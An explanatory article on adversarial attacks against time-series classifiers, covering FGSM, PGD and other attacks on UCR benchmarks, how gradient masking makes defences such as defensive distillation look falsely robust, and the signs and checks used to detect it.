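# Adversarial defences for time-series classifiers: adaptive attacks and gradient masking

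## What is a time-series classifier attacked with, and what does its robustness figure measure?

Time-series classification means assigning a label to an ordered sequence of measurements, such as labelling a heartbeat trace normal or abnormal, or the noise of a car engine faulty or not. Neural networks do this well, but like the networks that recognise images, they can be fooled into giving the wrong label by slight changes to the input in the right places. Researchers have published such attacks on time series since about 2018, and defences soon followed.

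The usual evidence for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test series that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. This figure depends on both the classifier and the attack.

### Classifiers and benchmark data

GunPoint is probably the best-known dataset in the field. It comes from filming two actors. In half of the scenarios, the actor aims a replica gun at a target at eye level, returns it to a holster at the waist and lets the hand rest. In the other half, the actor only points. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) describe filming the scene again with the same two people. Each action took five seconds at 30 frames a second, and they kept only the horizontal position of the centre of the hand in each frame. A classifier therefore receives 150 numbers and labels them "gun" or "point".

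GunPoint belongs to the UCR archive, which Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, first released in 2002 with 16 datasets. The archive grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018. Every dataset has a fixed division into training and test series, so that groups can reproduce each other's results. Many datasets are small. Beef, a set of meat spectra, has 30 training and 30 test series, so each test series accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the archive's series have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a change of 0.1 at one point in a series is a tenth of a standard deviation.

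Four types of model recur in the literature on attacks. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the series, learn the filter weights from the training data, and turn the filters' responses into class probabilities. ResNet, a frequent target, stacks nine such layers with shortcuts between them. InceptionTime averages the outputs of five networks that use filters of several lengths. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, process one measurement at a time and carry an internal state forward. New recurrent classifiers have become rare. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) counts 155 peer-reviewed classifiers for series with several channels, of which only 5 are recurrent.

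The standard distance-based model is one-nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping (1-NN DTW). DTW locally stretches and compresses two series to align them as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. The classifier gives a new series the label of the training series with the smallest total. ROCKET (Dempster, Petitjean and Webb, 2019) is a random-feature model that applies 10,000 filters with random, untrained weights. It records each filter's maximum response and proportion of positive responses, then trains a linear classifier on the resulting 20,000 features.

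On clean data, *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) reports mean accuracies over 112 UCR datasets of 87.4% for InceptionTime, 86.8% for ROCKET, 83.3% for ResNet and 75.6% for 1-NN DTW. An attacker cares instead about whether the model has a usable gradient, which is a set of slopes giving, for every time point, the direction in which a small change increases the model's error. Neural networks are built to have one, since they learn by following gradients. The label that 1-NN DTW returns doesn't provide one, because it stays constant until it jumps to another class. ROCKET is a mixed case because the maximum response has a slope, but the proportion of positive responses is based on a count and so is flat almost everywhere.

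### What the attacker knows and may change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The threat model specifies how large the change can be and what the attacker knows. A common convention limits the change at each time point separately, requiring $|x'_t - x_t| \le \varepsilon$ at every point $t$, where $x$ is the original series, $x'$ is the altered series and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the scores or labels that the model returns.

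*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case that helps motivate the convention. Arabica coffee sells for more than Robusta, and the beans can be distinguished by their spectra. A seller who can tamper with the recorded spectrum wants a Robusta curve that still looks ordinary but is classified as Arabica. The budget is a rough proxy for whether the curve still looks ordinary.

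### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the label $y$. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, and moves every point by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

A linear classifier with the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ answers "fault" when $s$ is positive. For the four-point series $x = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1, -0.4)$, the score is $1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.9$, so the classifier correctly answers "fault". With the logistic loss $J = \ln(1 + e^{-s})$, the gradient is about $-0.29$ times the weights, or $(-0.58, 0.29, -0.29, -0.29)$, and its signs are $(-, +, -, -)$. An attack with a budget of 0.2 moves each point by 0.2 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient,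 which produces the series $(0.3, 0.0, -0.1, -0.6)$. The new score is $0.6 - 0.0 - 0.1 - 0.6 = -0.1$, and the answer changes to "no fault".

The step lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$, which is the most that any permitted change can lower it. Any budget above 0.18 is enough to flip the label. Of the sixteen ways to move each of the four points up or down by 0.2, only this one flips the label, so random noise of the same size would usually leave the label unchanged. The sum of the absolute weights tends to grow with the number of points, so many tiny changes to a long series can add up to a large change in the score.

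In a neural network the gradient itself changes as the series moves, and a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back into the budget:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

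PGD starts at a random point within the budget. Attackers usually run it from several such points, and the attack succeeds if any run does. The older basic iterative method (BIM) uses the same update but starts at the original series.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input, with no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the model misclassifies. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) includes results for this attack, FGSM, BIM and PGD on UCR data, against three kinds of network.

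Other attacks don't use the target's gradient. Random search tries random changes within the budget and keeps those that lower the model's score for the correct class. A decision-based attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from a series the model already misclassifies, however different from the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. An attacker can also build a substitute network and attack that with gradients, hoping the result fools the target too. Some attackers train a second network to produce the altered series directly, an approach that *GENADA* (2026) continues for time series.

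### The first attacks across the UCR archive

In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied FGSM and BIM to the whole archive. They knew of only one earlier attack on a time-series classifier, against a nearest-neighbour model on a single simulated dataset. They trained a ResNet on each of the 85 datasets in the archive's 2015 edition and altered only the test series, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ throughout. The paper reports the loss of accuracy in per cent, but the figures must be percentage points, because Beef's losses of 56.7 and 66.7 correspond to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series.

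| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, mean of 85 datasets | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| ResNet on Beef (adulterated meat) | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet on FordA (engine noise) | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| ResNet on SmallKitchenAppliances (power use) | 38.4 | 57.0 |
| A second network, given the series made for ResNet | 38.2 | 42.8 |

The last row shows how the attack transfers to a second network, a plain convolutional one trained on the same data. The attackers used no information about this network, but its accuracy still fell by most of the amount that ResNet's did.

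DiatomSizeReduction was the only dataset where the attacks did not lower accuracy. ResNet had overfitted there and had only 30% accuracy on clean data. The attack's design may also have contributed. It did not use the true test labels, so it presumably pushed each series away from the model's own prediction. When that prediction was already wrong, the attack could change it to the correct class.

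Short series were harder to attack, which fits the arithmetic of the linear example. ItalyPowerDemand, whose 24-point series are the shortest in the archive, was the second hardest dataset to attack. On the example series the paper plots, both methods needed a budget of at least 0.3. Three simulated datasets were also among the six hardest. The paper speculates that people designed their classes to look distinct, so changes too small to notice cannot move a series from one class to another.

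The experiment showed that undefended networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks on time-series data. It used one main architecture, one budget and two closely related attacks, and it tested no defences.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

A user of the classifier wants to know $R$, the share of test series for which the model correctly labels *every* version within the budget. An attack $A$ tries one altered version of each series, or perhaps a few thousand, out of infinitely many, and the measured figure $R_A$ is the share of series that survive it. Every series that counts towards $R$ survives the attack, but a series may also survive because the attack missed a version that the model mislabels, so $R \le R_A$ for every attack. An evaluator who runs several attacks, and counts a series as robust only if it withstands all of them, gets a lower figure that is closer to $R$.

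If FGSM fails against the linear classifier, no other perturbation within the budget can change the label. At a budget of 0.15, for example, FGSM lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.15, which leaves the label unchanged, and no other perturbation within that budget could lower the score further. With a network, a failed FGSM attack does not rule out a successful attack within the same budget.

In the 2019 results, BIM reduced accuracy by an average of 13.7 points more than FGSM on the same networks with the same budget. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have given a mean robust accuracy 13.7 points higher, although the networks were no more robust. On FordA, as the budget grew, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM stopped finding examples that fooled the network. A larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so $R$ cannot rise with $\varepsilon$, and the network had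 not become more robust at the larger budgets where FGSM failed.

An attack with more steps is not always a stronger test, though. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) attacks an LSTM that infers from brain-wave readings whether a person's eyes are open. The model's accuracy fell from 82.5% on clean data to 58.5% under FGSM, 62.4% under PGD and 72.8% under BIM, and Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is the strongest of the three. That is hard to accept as a general conclusion, because an iterative attacker with the same budget can reproduce FGSM by taking one full-sized step, so a well-tuned iterative attack should do at least as well. Galib and Bashyal tuned the budget (0.1 to 0.3) and the step size (0.1 to 0.2) separately for each attack and model, so the three figures may not refer to the same budget. Reporting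 only the BIM result would have made the model look over 14 points more robust than reporting only the FGSM result.

### Why a defence needs an adaptive attack

A defence can raise $R_A$ by removing adversarial examples, which is the aim, or by only stopping attack $A$ from finding them. Gradient masking, for instance, leaves adversarial examples in place, but the gradients no longer lead to them. Robust accuracy rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence to target its weak points. Real attackers can also design such attacks, at least once a defence is public, and need not use the method the defender tested. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noted, citing a survey of work on images, that most detectors of adversarial examples fail against attacks designed to fool them.

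The same paper suggested that nearest-neighbour classifiers with DTW might help against adversarial examples. They would look highly robust on a naive test with FGSM, because the label from 1-NN DTW gives FGSM no gradient to follow, so the attack cannot alter the series and accuracy does not fall. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, instead trained a student neural network to reproduce the labels that 1-NN DTW gives. They used the student's gradients to train a second network that alters series, then tested the altered series on the original classifier. Their black-box version used only predicted labels and none of the target's training data. They report that 1-NN DTW was vulnerable on all 42 UCR datasets they tried.

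Their method penalises large changes instead of enforcing a fixed $\varepsilon$, so its results do not give robust accuracy at a stated budget and do not justify ranking 1-NN DTW below ResNet. They do show that a classifier without gradients can still be vulnerable to gradient-based attacks.

Robustness measured with an adaptive attack is still only an upper bound, because another attack might succeed where this one failed. How much confidence the figure deserves depends on how much effort and skill went into the attack. A lower bound requires a certified radius, a distance within which a proof rules out any change of label.

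## How does gradient masking make a vulnerable classifier look robust?

FGSM and PGD rely on the classifier's gradient to choose the direction in which to change a series. If the gradient is zero, random or wrong, both attacks can fail even when a change well within the perturbation limit would flip the label.

### From a missing gradient to three kinds of masking

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues gave the name "gradient masking" to any defence that produces a model without useful gradients, such as using a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a neural network. This hides the directions in which the model is sensitive, but an attacker can find them in a substitute model.

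Papernot and colleagues also found signs of masking in networks trained on adversarial examples. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples computed from the network's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed from a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. The substitute attack used less information about the network, so its higher success rate is a sign of masking. When the training budget was also 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against very small changes only flattens the model close to its training data, and that training against larger changes is more promising. But both tests used only FGSM, and a network can withstand FGSM while failing completely under PGD.

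Two years later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented, without proof, as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks tailored to those seven broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the budget specified for each defence. Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows from a defence's design rather than being learned by the network in training, and they distinguish three kinds.

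Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because a step in the computation is discontinuous or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 changes the first zero to a one. The slope is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist.

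Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be of little use for the next. The defenders had tried an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns, but Athalye and colleagues found that the attack overfitted to those patterns. Their own attack averaged gradients over fresh random choices. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) similarly attribute much of the apparent robustness of noise-injecting defences to stochastic gradients in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

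Gradients can vanish or explode in very long computations because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive steps, and a product of many slopes tends towards zero or grows without limit. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild each image before classification, and its developers thought this problem made an attack through the whole process impractical. Athalye and colleagues avoided the long product by using an approximate gradient for the rebuilding step.

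| Kind of masking | Defence | Accuracy in the defenders' tests | Accuracy under the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

All of these figures are for images, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Thermometer encoding had seemed even more robust when combined with adversarial training, at 80% accuracy, but the fitted attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

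Gradient masking probably has other causes besides these three. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain targets, can mask gradients without any of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes scores the correct class higher than the other by a margin $m$ of 150 on some series. Let $w$ be the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and suppose the absolute values of its entries sum to 2,000. An attacker who can change each value in the series by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower the margin by up to $0.1 \times 2000 = 200$, to $-50$, which flips the label. Any $\varepsilon$ above $150/2000 = 0.075$ is enough.

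FGSM nevertheless leaves the series where it is. The usual cross-entropy loss for two classes is $J = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,w \approx -e^{-150}\,w .$$

The factor $e^{-150}$ is about $7 \times 10^{-66}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero at every point. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original series.

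PGD does no better, however many steps it takes, because the gradient rounds to zero at every step. Its random start changes the margin too little to prevent this. If the series has 150 points with equal weights, a random start typically shifts the margin by about 9, but the margin has to fall to about 104 before the gradient stops rounding to zero. Even a large number of restarts probably wouldn't help.

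Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, because it cannot change which score is larger. The margin becomes 1.5, the factor in front of the weights becomes $1/(1+e^{1.5}) \approx 0.18$, and the gradient again has the right sign at every point. One FGSM step with a budget of 0.1 then produces a series on which the *original* classifier has a margin of $-50$. A white-box attacker can make this change on a private copy of the model.

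This is what Athalye and colleagues call a shattered gradient, caused here by numerical instability. The computer stores the wrong value for the gradient even though the formula is correct.

### Why defensive distillation failed

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had proposed a defence with much the same flaw in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Defensive distillation changes the softmax, the last layer of a network, which turns the class scores $z_i$ into probabilities. It divides the scores by a temperature $T$:

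$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as $T = 100$, and records its probabilities for each training example. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

The argument for the defence was that a high temperature makes the network smoother. For fixed scores, the slopes of the probabilities shrink as $T$ rises. The paper suggested that the trained weights would keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis. The tests seemed to support it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small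 colour photographs, it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%.

The phrase "for fixed scores" is the weak point, because training changes the scores. To give a confident answer after division by 100, the network learns scores about 100 times as large, and at $T = 1$ those scores go into the softmax undivided. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the sum of the scores' absolute values had a mean of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The distilled network is therefore like the linear classifier with a margin of 150.

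The original paper reported a sign of gradient masking but presented it as evidence of lower sensitivity. At $T = 100$, the mean size of the gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The experiments ran in 32-bit arithmetic, so many of these gradients were either zero or close to the smallest positive number the computer could store.

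Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the scores by $T$ and making two smaller changes. It then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the figures don't show that distillation makes a network weaker, but it is hard to see any protection in them. Papernot and McDaniel themselves accepted the diagnosis in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that the defence destroys the gradients that attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error", and proposed a revised version.

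Some attacks on distilled networks failed for reasons other than saturation. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describes an attack that used the raw scores, which do not saturate, and still failed. The attack weighted all score changes equally, including changes to classes that had no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnified those irrelevant changes. FGSM also continued to fail after division by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Their own new attacks succeeded on every image they tried, so FGSM's failure reflects the limits of FGSM more than the robustness of the network.

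The problem arises between the scores and the loss, so it doesn't depend on the input being an image. Time-series networks usually have the same softmax and loss as image networks.

### Masking that nobody intended

Even an undefended network can look robust under a weak attack. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) reports that FGSM with a budget of 8/255 left an undefended CIFAR-10 network trained for 20 epochs with 3.0% accuracy, and one of the same design trained for 100 epochs with 43.0%. PGD reduced both to zero. The difference under FGSM may be due to larger output scores after longer training, though Gomes does not test this.

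Time-series classifiers have further sources of masking. In a recurrent network, the internal state after point $t$ is $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so an early point affects the final state only through all the later updates. Its gradient is a product with one factor for each update:

$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

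Gradients can vanish or explode in a long computation like this one. In a GunPoint series of 150 points, 149 updates follow the first point. If each update halves the gradient, together they multiply it by $2^{-149}$, the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. Halving that number again would give zero. If each update multiplied the gradient by 0.9 instead, the combined factor would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

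The second value would not stop FGSM or PGD. Both attacks use only the gradient's sign, so they move a point as far when its gradient is $10^{-7}$ as when it is 1. They fail to perturb the point usefully only when its gradient rounds to zero or rounding errors make the sign unreliable. A fading gradient may also be accurate. If the updates halve the influence of earlier points regardless of the state, changes to the start of the series have almost no effect, and the network is robust to them. Masking occurs only if a change within the budget has a much larger effect than the local slope suggests. This could happen in an LSTM or a GRU, where gates control how much of the old state survives each update. A gate may be shut on the original series, with a slope near zero, but open when the series changes by $\varepsilon$.

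Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *TSFool* that the loop in a recurrent network prevents direct differentiation, so gradient attacks lack most of the information they need. They acknowledge that an attacker can unroll the loop into a long chain of steps, but consider this inefficient and hard to scale. This seems too strong as a general claim, since people normally train recurrent networks by unrolling them. In the paper's own experiments, FGSM and PGD attacks on LSTM classifiers took on average about 0.002 and 0.13 seconds per series.

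The TSFool attack doesn't follow gradients. It first builds a simpler model, a kind of finite automaton, that imitates the LSTM. It then looks for a test series that the automaton labels correctly and the LSTM gets wrong. It takes the closest series of the same class that the LSTM gets right, moves it towards the mislabelled one until the LSTM's label is about to change, and adds a little random noise to change it.

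| Attack | Follows gradients? | Mean success on 10 UCR datasets | ECG200 | GunPoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 72.12% | 64.00% | 78.67% |
| PGD | Yes | 76.84% | 67.00% | 85.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 69.90% | 73.00% | 76.67% |
| HopSkipJump | No, labels only | 83.17% | 74.00% | 93.33% |
| TSFool | No | 87.76% | 94.29% | 100.00% |
| *LSTM accuracy on clean data* | | | 74.00% | 93.33% |

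Unlike PGD, HopSkipJump has no fixed perturbation budget, so it can make larger changes to difficult series. This may help explain why it beats all three gradient attacks in the table despite using only predicted labels, and the result is therefore not clear evidence of gradient masking.

The success rates may also be misleading. On ECG200, which has two classes, three of the nine rival attacks scored exactly 74%, the LSTM's clean accuracy, and none scored higher. Success was probably measured as the share of series that the LSTM mislabelled after the attack. An attack that flipped every label would then correct the 26% that were already wrong and score 74%. If so, the Carlini-Wagner attack's 73% is close to the maximum. Its changes were also the same average size as TSFool's by the paper's own measure, so the gradients on ECG200 appear to have been usable. TSFool avoids the 74% limit because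 it chooses its targets from series that the LSTM labels correctly. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusions hold when the rival attacks use the same targets, but a better attack on LSTMs isn't by itself evidence that LSTMs mask their gradients.

Masking is easier to show in ROCKET. Half of its 20,000 features each measure the proportion of a filter's responses that are positive. If a filter gives the four responses $(0.05, 0.02, -0.30, 0.04)$, the proportion is 0.75. Lowering every response by 0.06 makes all four negative and reduces the proportion to 0, but the proportion's gradient at the original values is zero. A naive PGD attack therefore gets its gradient only from the other half of the features, the maximum responses. That gradient looks normal, but it may well push the series in a direction that the proportion features counteract. This is harder to notice than a gradient of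 zero, because the attack still changes the series and sometimes succeeds. An attacker who knows about the problem can use a smooth approximation of the proportion when computing gradients.

With 1-NN DTW, the gradient disappears at the last step. Suppose a series is at a DTW distance of 4.0 from the nearest "gun" example and 4.3 from the nearest "point" example. If one value in the series changes slightly, both distances change gradually. The best alignment sometimes switches, but this puts a kink in the distance rather than a jump, so the difference between the two distances, here 0.3, has a usable slope almost everywhere. That slope is lost when the classifier outputs only the label of the nearer example. A white-box attacker can work with the distances directly. An attacker who sees only labels can train a substitute, as Karim and colleagues did with their student network. *Adversarial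 Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, makes the same point about decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers in general.

### How masking differs from real smoothness

A robust classifier can also have a small gradient. Suppose a second linear classifier has the same margin of 150, but its weights have absolute values that sum to only 500. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attacker can lower its margin by at most 50, so no permitted change flips the label. Its loss gradient also contains the factor $e^{-150}$ and rounds to zero. FGSM and PGD therefore find no adversarial example for either classifier, although one exists for the first.

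Dividing the scores by 100 lets FGSM flip the first classifier's label, while the second still has a margin of 100 on its original scale. The smallest budget that reaches the decision boundary is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. It is 0.075 for the first classifier and 0.3 for the second, and rescaling the scores does not change it. In a neural network, the slope varies with the input, so this ratio is only a local estimate of the distance to the boundary.

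Gomes draws the same distinction between a robust model, whose boundary is further from the data, and a masked model, whose boundary is nearby but whose gradient points elsewhere. One network in the study trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. An FGSM attack with that budget raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 71.0% on clean images to 88.5%, but PGD reduced it to 0%. A network trained on PGD examples with the same budget was much more robust, with 23.0% accuracy under PGD, even though its accuracy under FGSM was only 27.0%.

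Gomes also plotted the loss along the direction of the gradient. For an undefended network, the loss rises quickly and stays high, while for a robust network it rises much more slowly. For a masked network, it rises sharply very close to the original image and then falls again, so an attack that takes one full-sized step ends up past the peak. A masked network can therefore have a large gradient at the starting point, so the gradient's size alone isn't enough to tell whether a network is masked.

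Deliberately making gradients small does not always produce masking either. Gomes trained some networks with a penalty on the size of their gradients, which makes masking an obvious concern. At a budget of 8/255, the network with the heaviest penalty had 18.5% accuracy under FGSM, 13.0% under PGD and 10.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The undefended networks had 0% under AutoAttack. The penalty lowered clean accuracy considerably, to 63.5%, but the small gain in robustness seems to be real.

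## Which signs show that gradients are masked?

Someone judging a published defence can usually see a table of accuracies but not the network's gradients. Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in such results that suggest masking, though they note that the list may not cover every case. A well-run white-box attack should produce none of these patterns, because each one means the attacker had a better option available.

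### Five suspicious patterns

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative attack with the same budget, because the iterative attacker can reproduce it. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD has probably got stuck or is badly tuned. Bad tuning may explain this result for Galib and Bashyal's LSTM.

Gomes adds that a very large gap in the other direction is also suspicious. Training on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 is unstable. One network trained this way had 33.5% accuracy under FGSM and 27.5% under PGD, while another had 73.0% and 0%. In the second network, the gradient at the original image is misleading, and PGD succeeds only because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

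A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack at the same budget either, since an attacker who knows the model's parameters is free to ignore them. Yet examples from a substitute model fooled Papernot and colleagues' digit classifier nearly four times as often as examples from its own gradient. Kulkarni and Weng (2024) report a milder case in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*. Their defence runs an adversarially trained image network once to get a provisional label, then again using only the neurons that matter most for that label. One version had 59.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.2% for the original network. Kulkarni and Weng then added attacks, most of which computed their changes on the original network, and accuracy fell to 56.1%, no better than without the defence. Attacks that ignored the defence had found examples that AutoAttack missed.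 A version that adds random noise in the first run kept a gain of 1.3 points.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, even with 100,000 or more draws per input, because random changes mostly cancel out. Take a linear classifier with equal weights on 150 points. If every point moves up or down at random by the full budget, the score typically changes by $\sqrt{150} \approx 12$ units, while following the gradient changes it by 150. Even the best of 100,000 draws would achieve only a little over a third of the gradient's effect. But on a series of 24 points, the best draw would typically get 22 of the 24 directions right and achieve 83% of the effect. A narrow win for random search is therefore weaker evidence of masking when the series is short.

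A random search that finds no adversarial examples is weak evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure.

Accuracy should also never rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can reuse the examples that worked with a smaller one. Under FGSM, accuracy did rise on FordA and on the network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy that stays level is weaker evidence of masking than accuracy that rises, because few series may have a decision boundary between the two budgets.

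Finally, accuracy should reach zero when the budget has no limit, because the attacker can simply replace a "gun" series with a "point" series. For time series, a finite budget is enough. If the classifier gives another series $z$ a different label from $x$, then a budget of

$$\varepsilon = \max_t |x_t - z_t|$$

is certain to allow a change of label. An evaluator can therefore calculate a budget at which a working attack must succeed on every series.

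*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses an image defence whose developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, and a classifier can give that square only one label. A better attack reduced accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031.

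### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a defended network that labels 92% of 200 clean test series correctly.

| Attack (accuracy, %) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76 | 62 | 49 | not run |
| BIM, 20 steps of 0.005 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Random search, 100,000 draws per series | 88 | 84 | 77 | not run |

Three of the five signs of gradient masking are present. A one-step attack is more effective than a twenty-step attack at budgets of 0.2 and 0.4, BIM is no more effective with a larger budget, and the classifier keeps 71% accuracy against BIM even when the budget is unlimited.

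The same attack settings could produce all three patterns on an undefended network, so the patterns don't show that the defence masks its gradients. Twenty steps of 0.005 can move a point by at most 0.1, so BIM never used more than the smallest budget, and all four of its figures come from the same altered series. Carlini and colleagues warn against default settings because people have tuned them on existing defences, and they may work badly on a new one.

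In the next run, the evaluator should scale the step size with the budget, for example 100 steps of $\varepsilon/10$, or 100 steps of 0.5 when there is no limit. If BIM then beats FGSM at every budget and reduces accuracy to zero without a limit, the earlier settings caused the problem. If accuracy without a limit is still, say, 60%, masking is more likely. The evaluator should then count the series whose gradient is exactly zero, repeat the attack using the raw scores, and try a black-box attack. Either way, FGSM's 49% remains an upper bound on the network's true robustness at a budget of 0.4.

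### Masked models that pass

Developers of defences often use the list as evidence that their gradients are not masked. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, offers three of the five checks to support this claim about an image defence.

Popovic and colleagues argue against this using the example of Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five patterns. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image networks with and without the noise. At a budget of 4/255, one form of the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without it.

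The noise probably weakens the gradient without destroying it. PGD still beat FGSM on this network, so comparing the two attacks would not have suggested masking. The counterexample is not quite complete, because Popovic and colleagues took the clean checklist results from the defence's own paper and did not rerun the checklist on the networks they trained.

In Gomes's results, an image defence called Feature Scatter also came close to passing the tests for masking. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under a black-box attack, and PGD with no limit on the budget reduced it to zero. However, AutoAttack reduced it to 39.0% at 8/255. The main sign of masking was that doubling the budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 6 points, while nine of the other ten published defences in the study lost at least 26.

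### Checking how the attack ran

An accuracy table shows only the outcome of an attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six automatic checks on the attack itself.

| Indicator | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero at every point of the input, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by an average of 10% or more |
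| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later point that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The altered input fools the stand-in model used for the attack, but not the defended model |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the budget |

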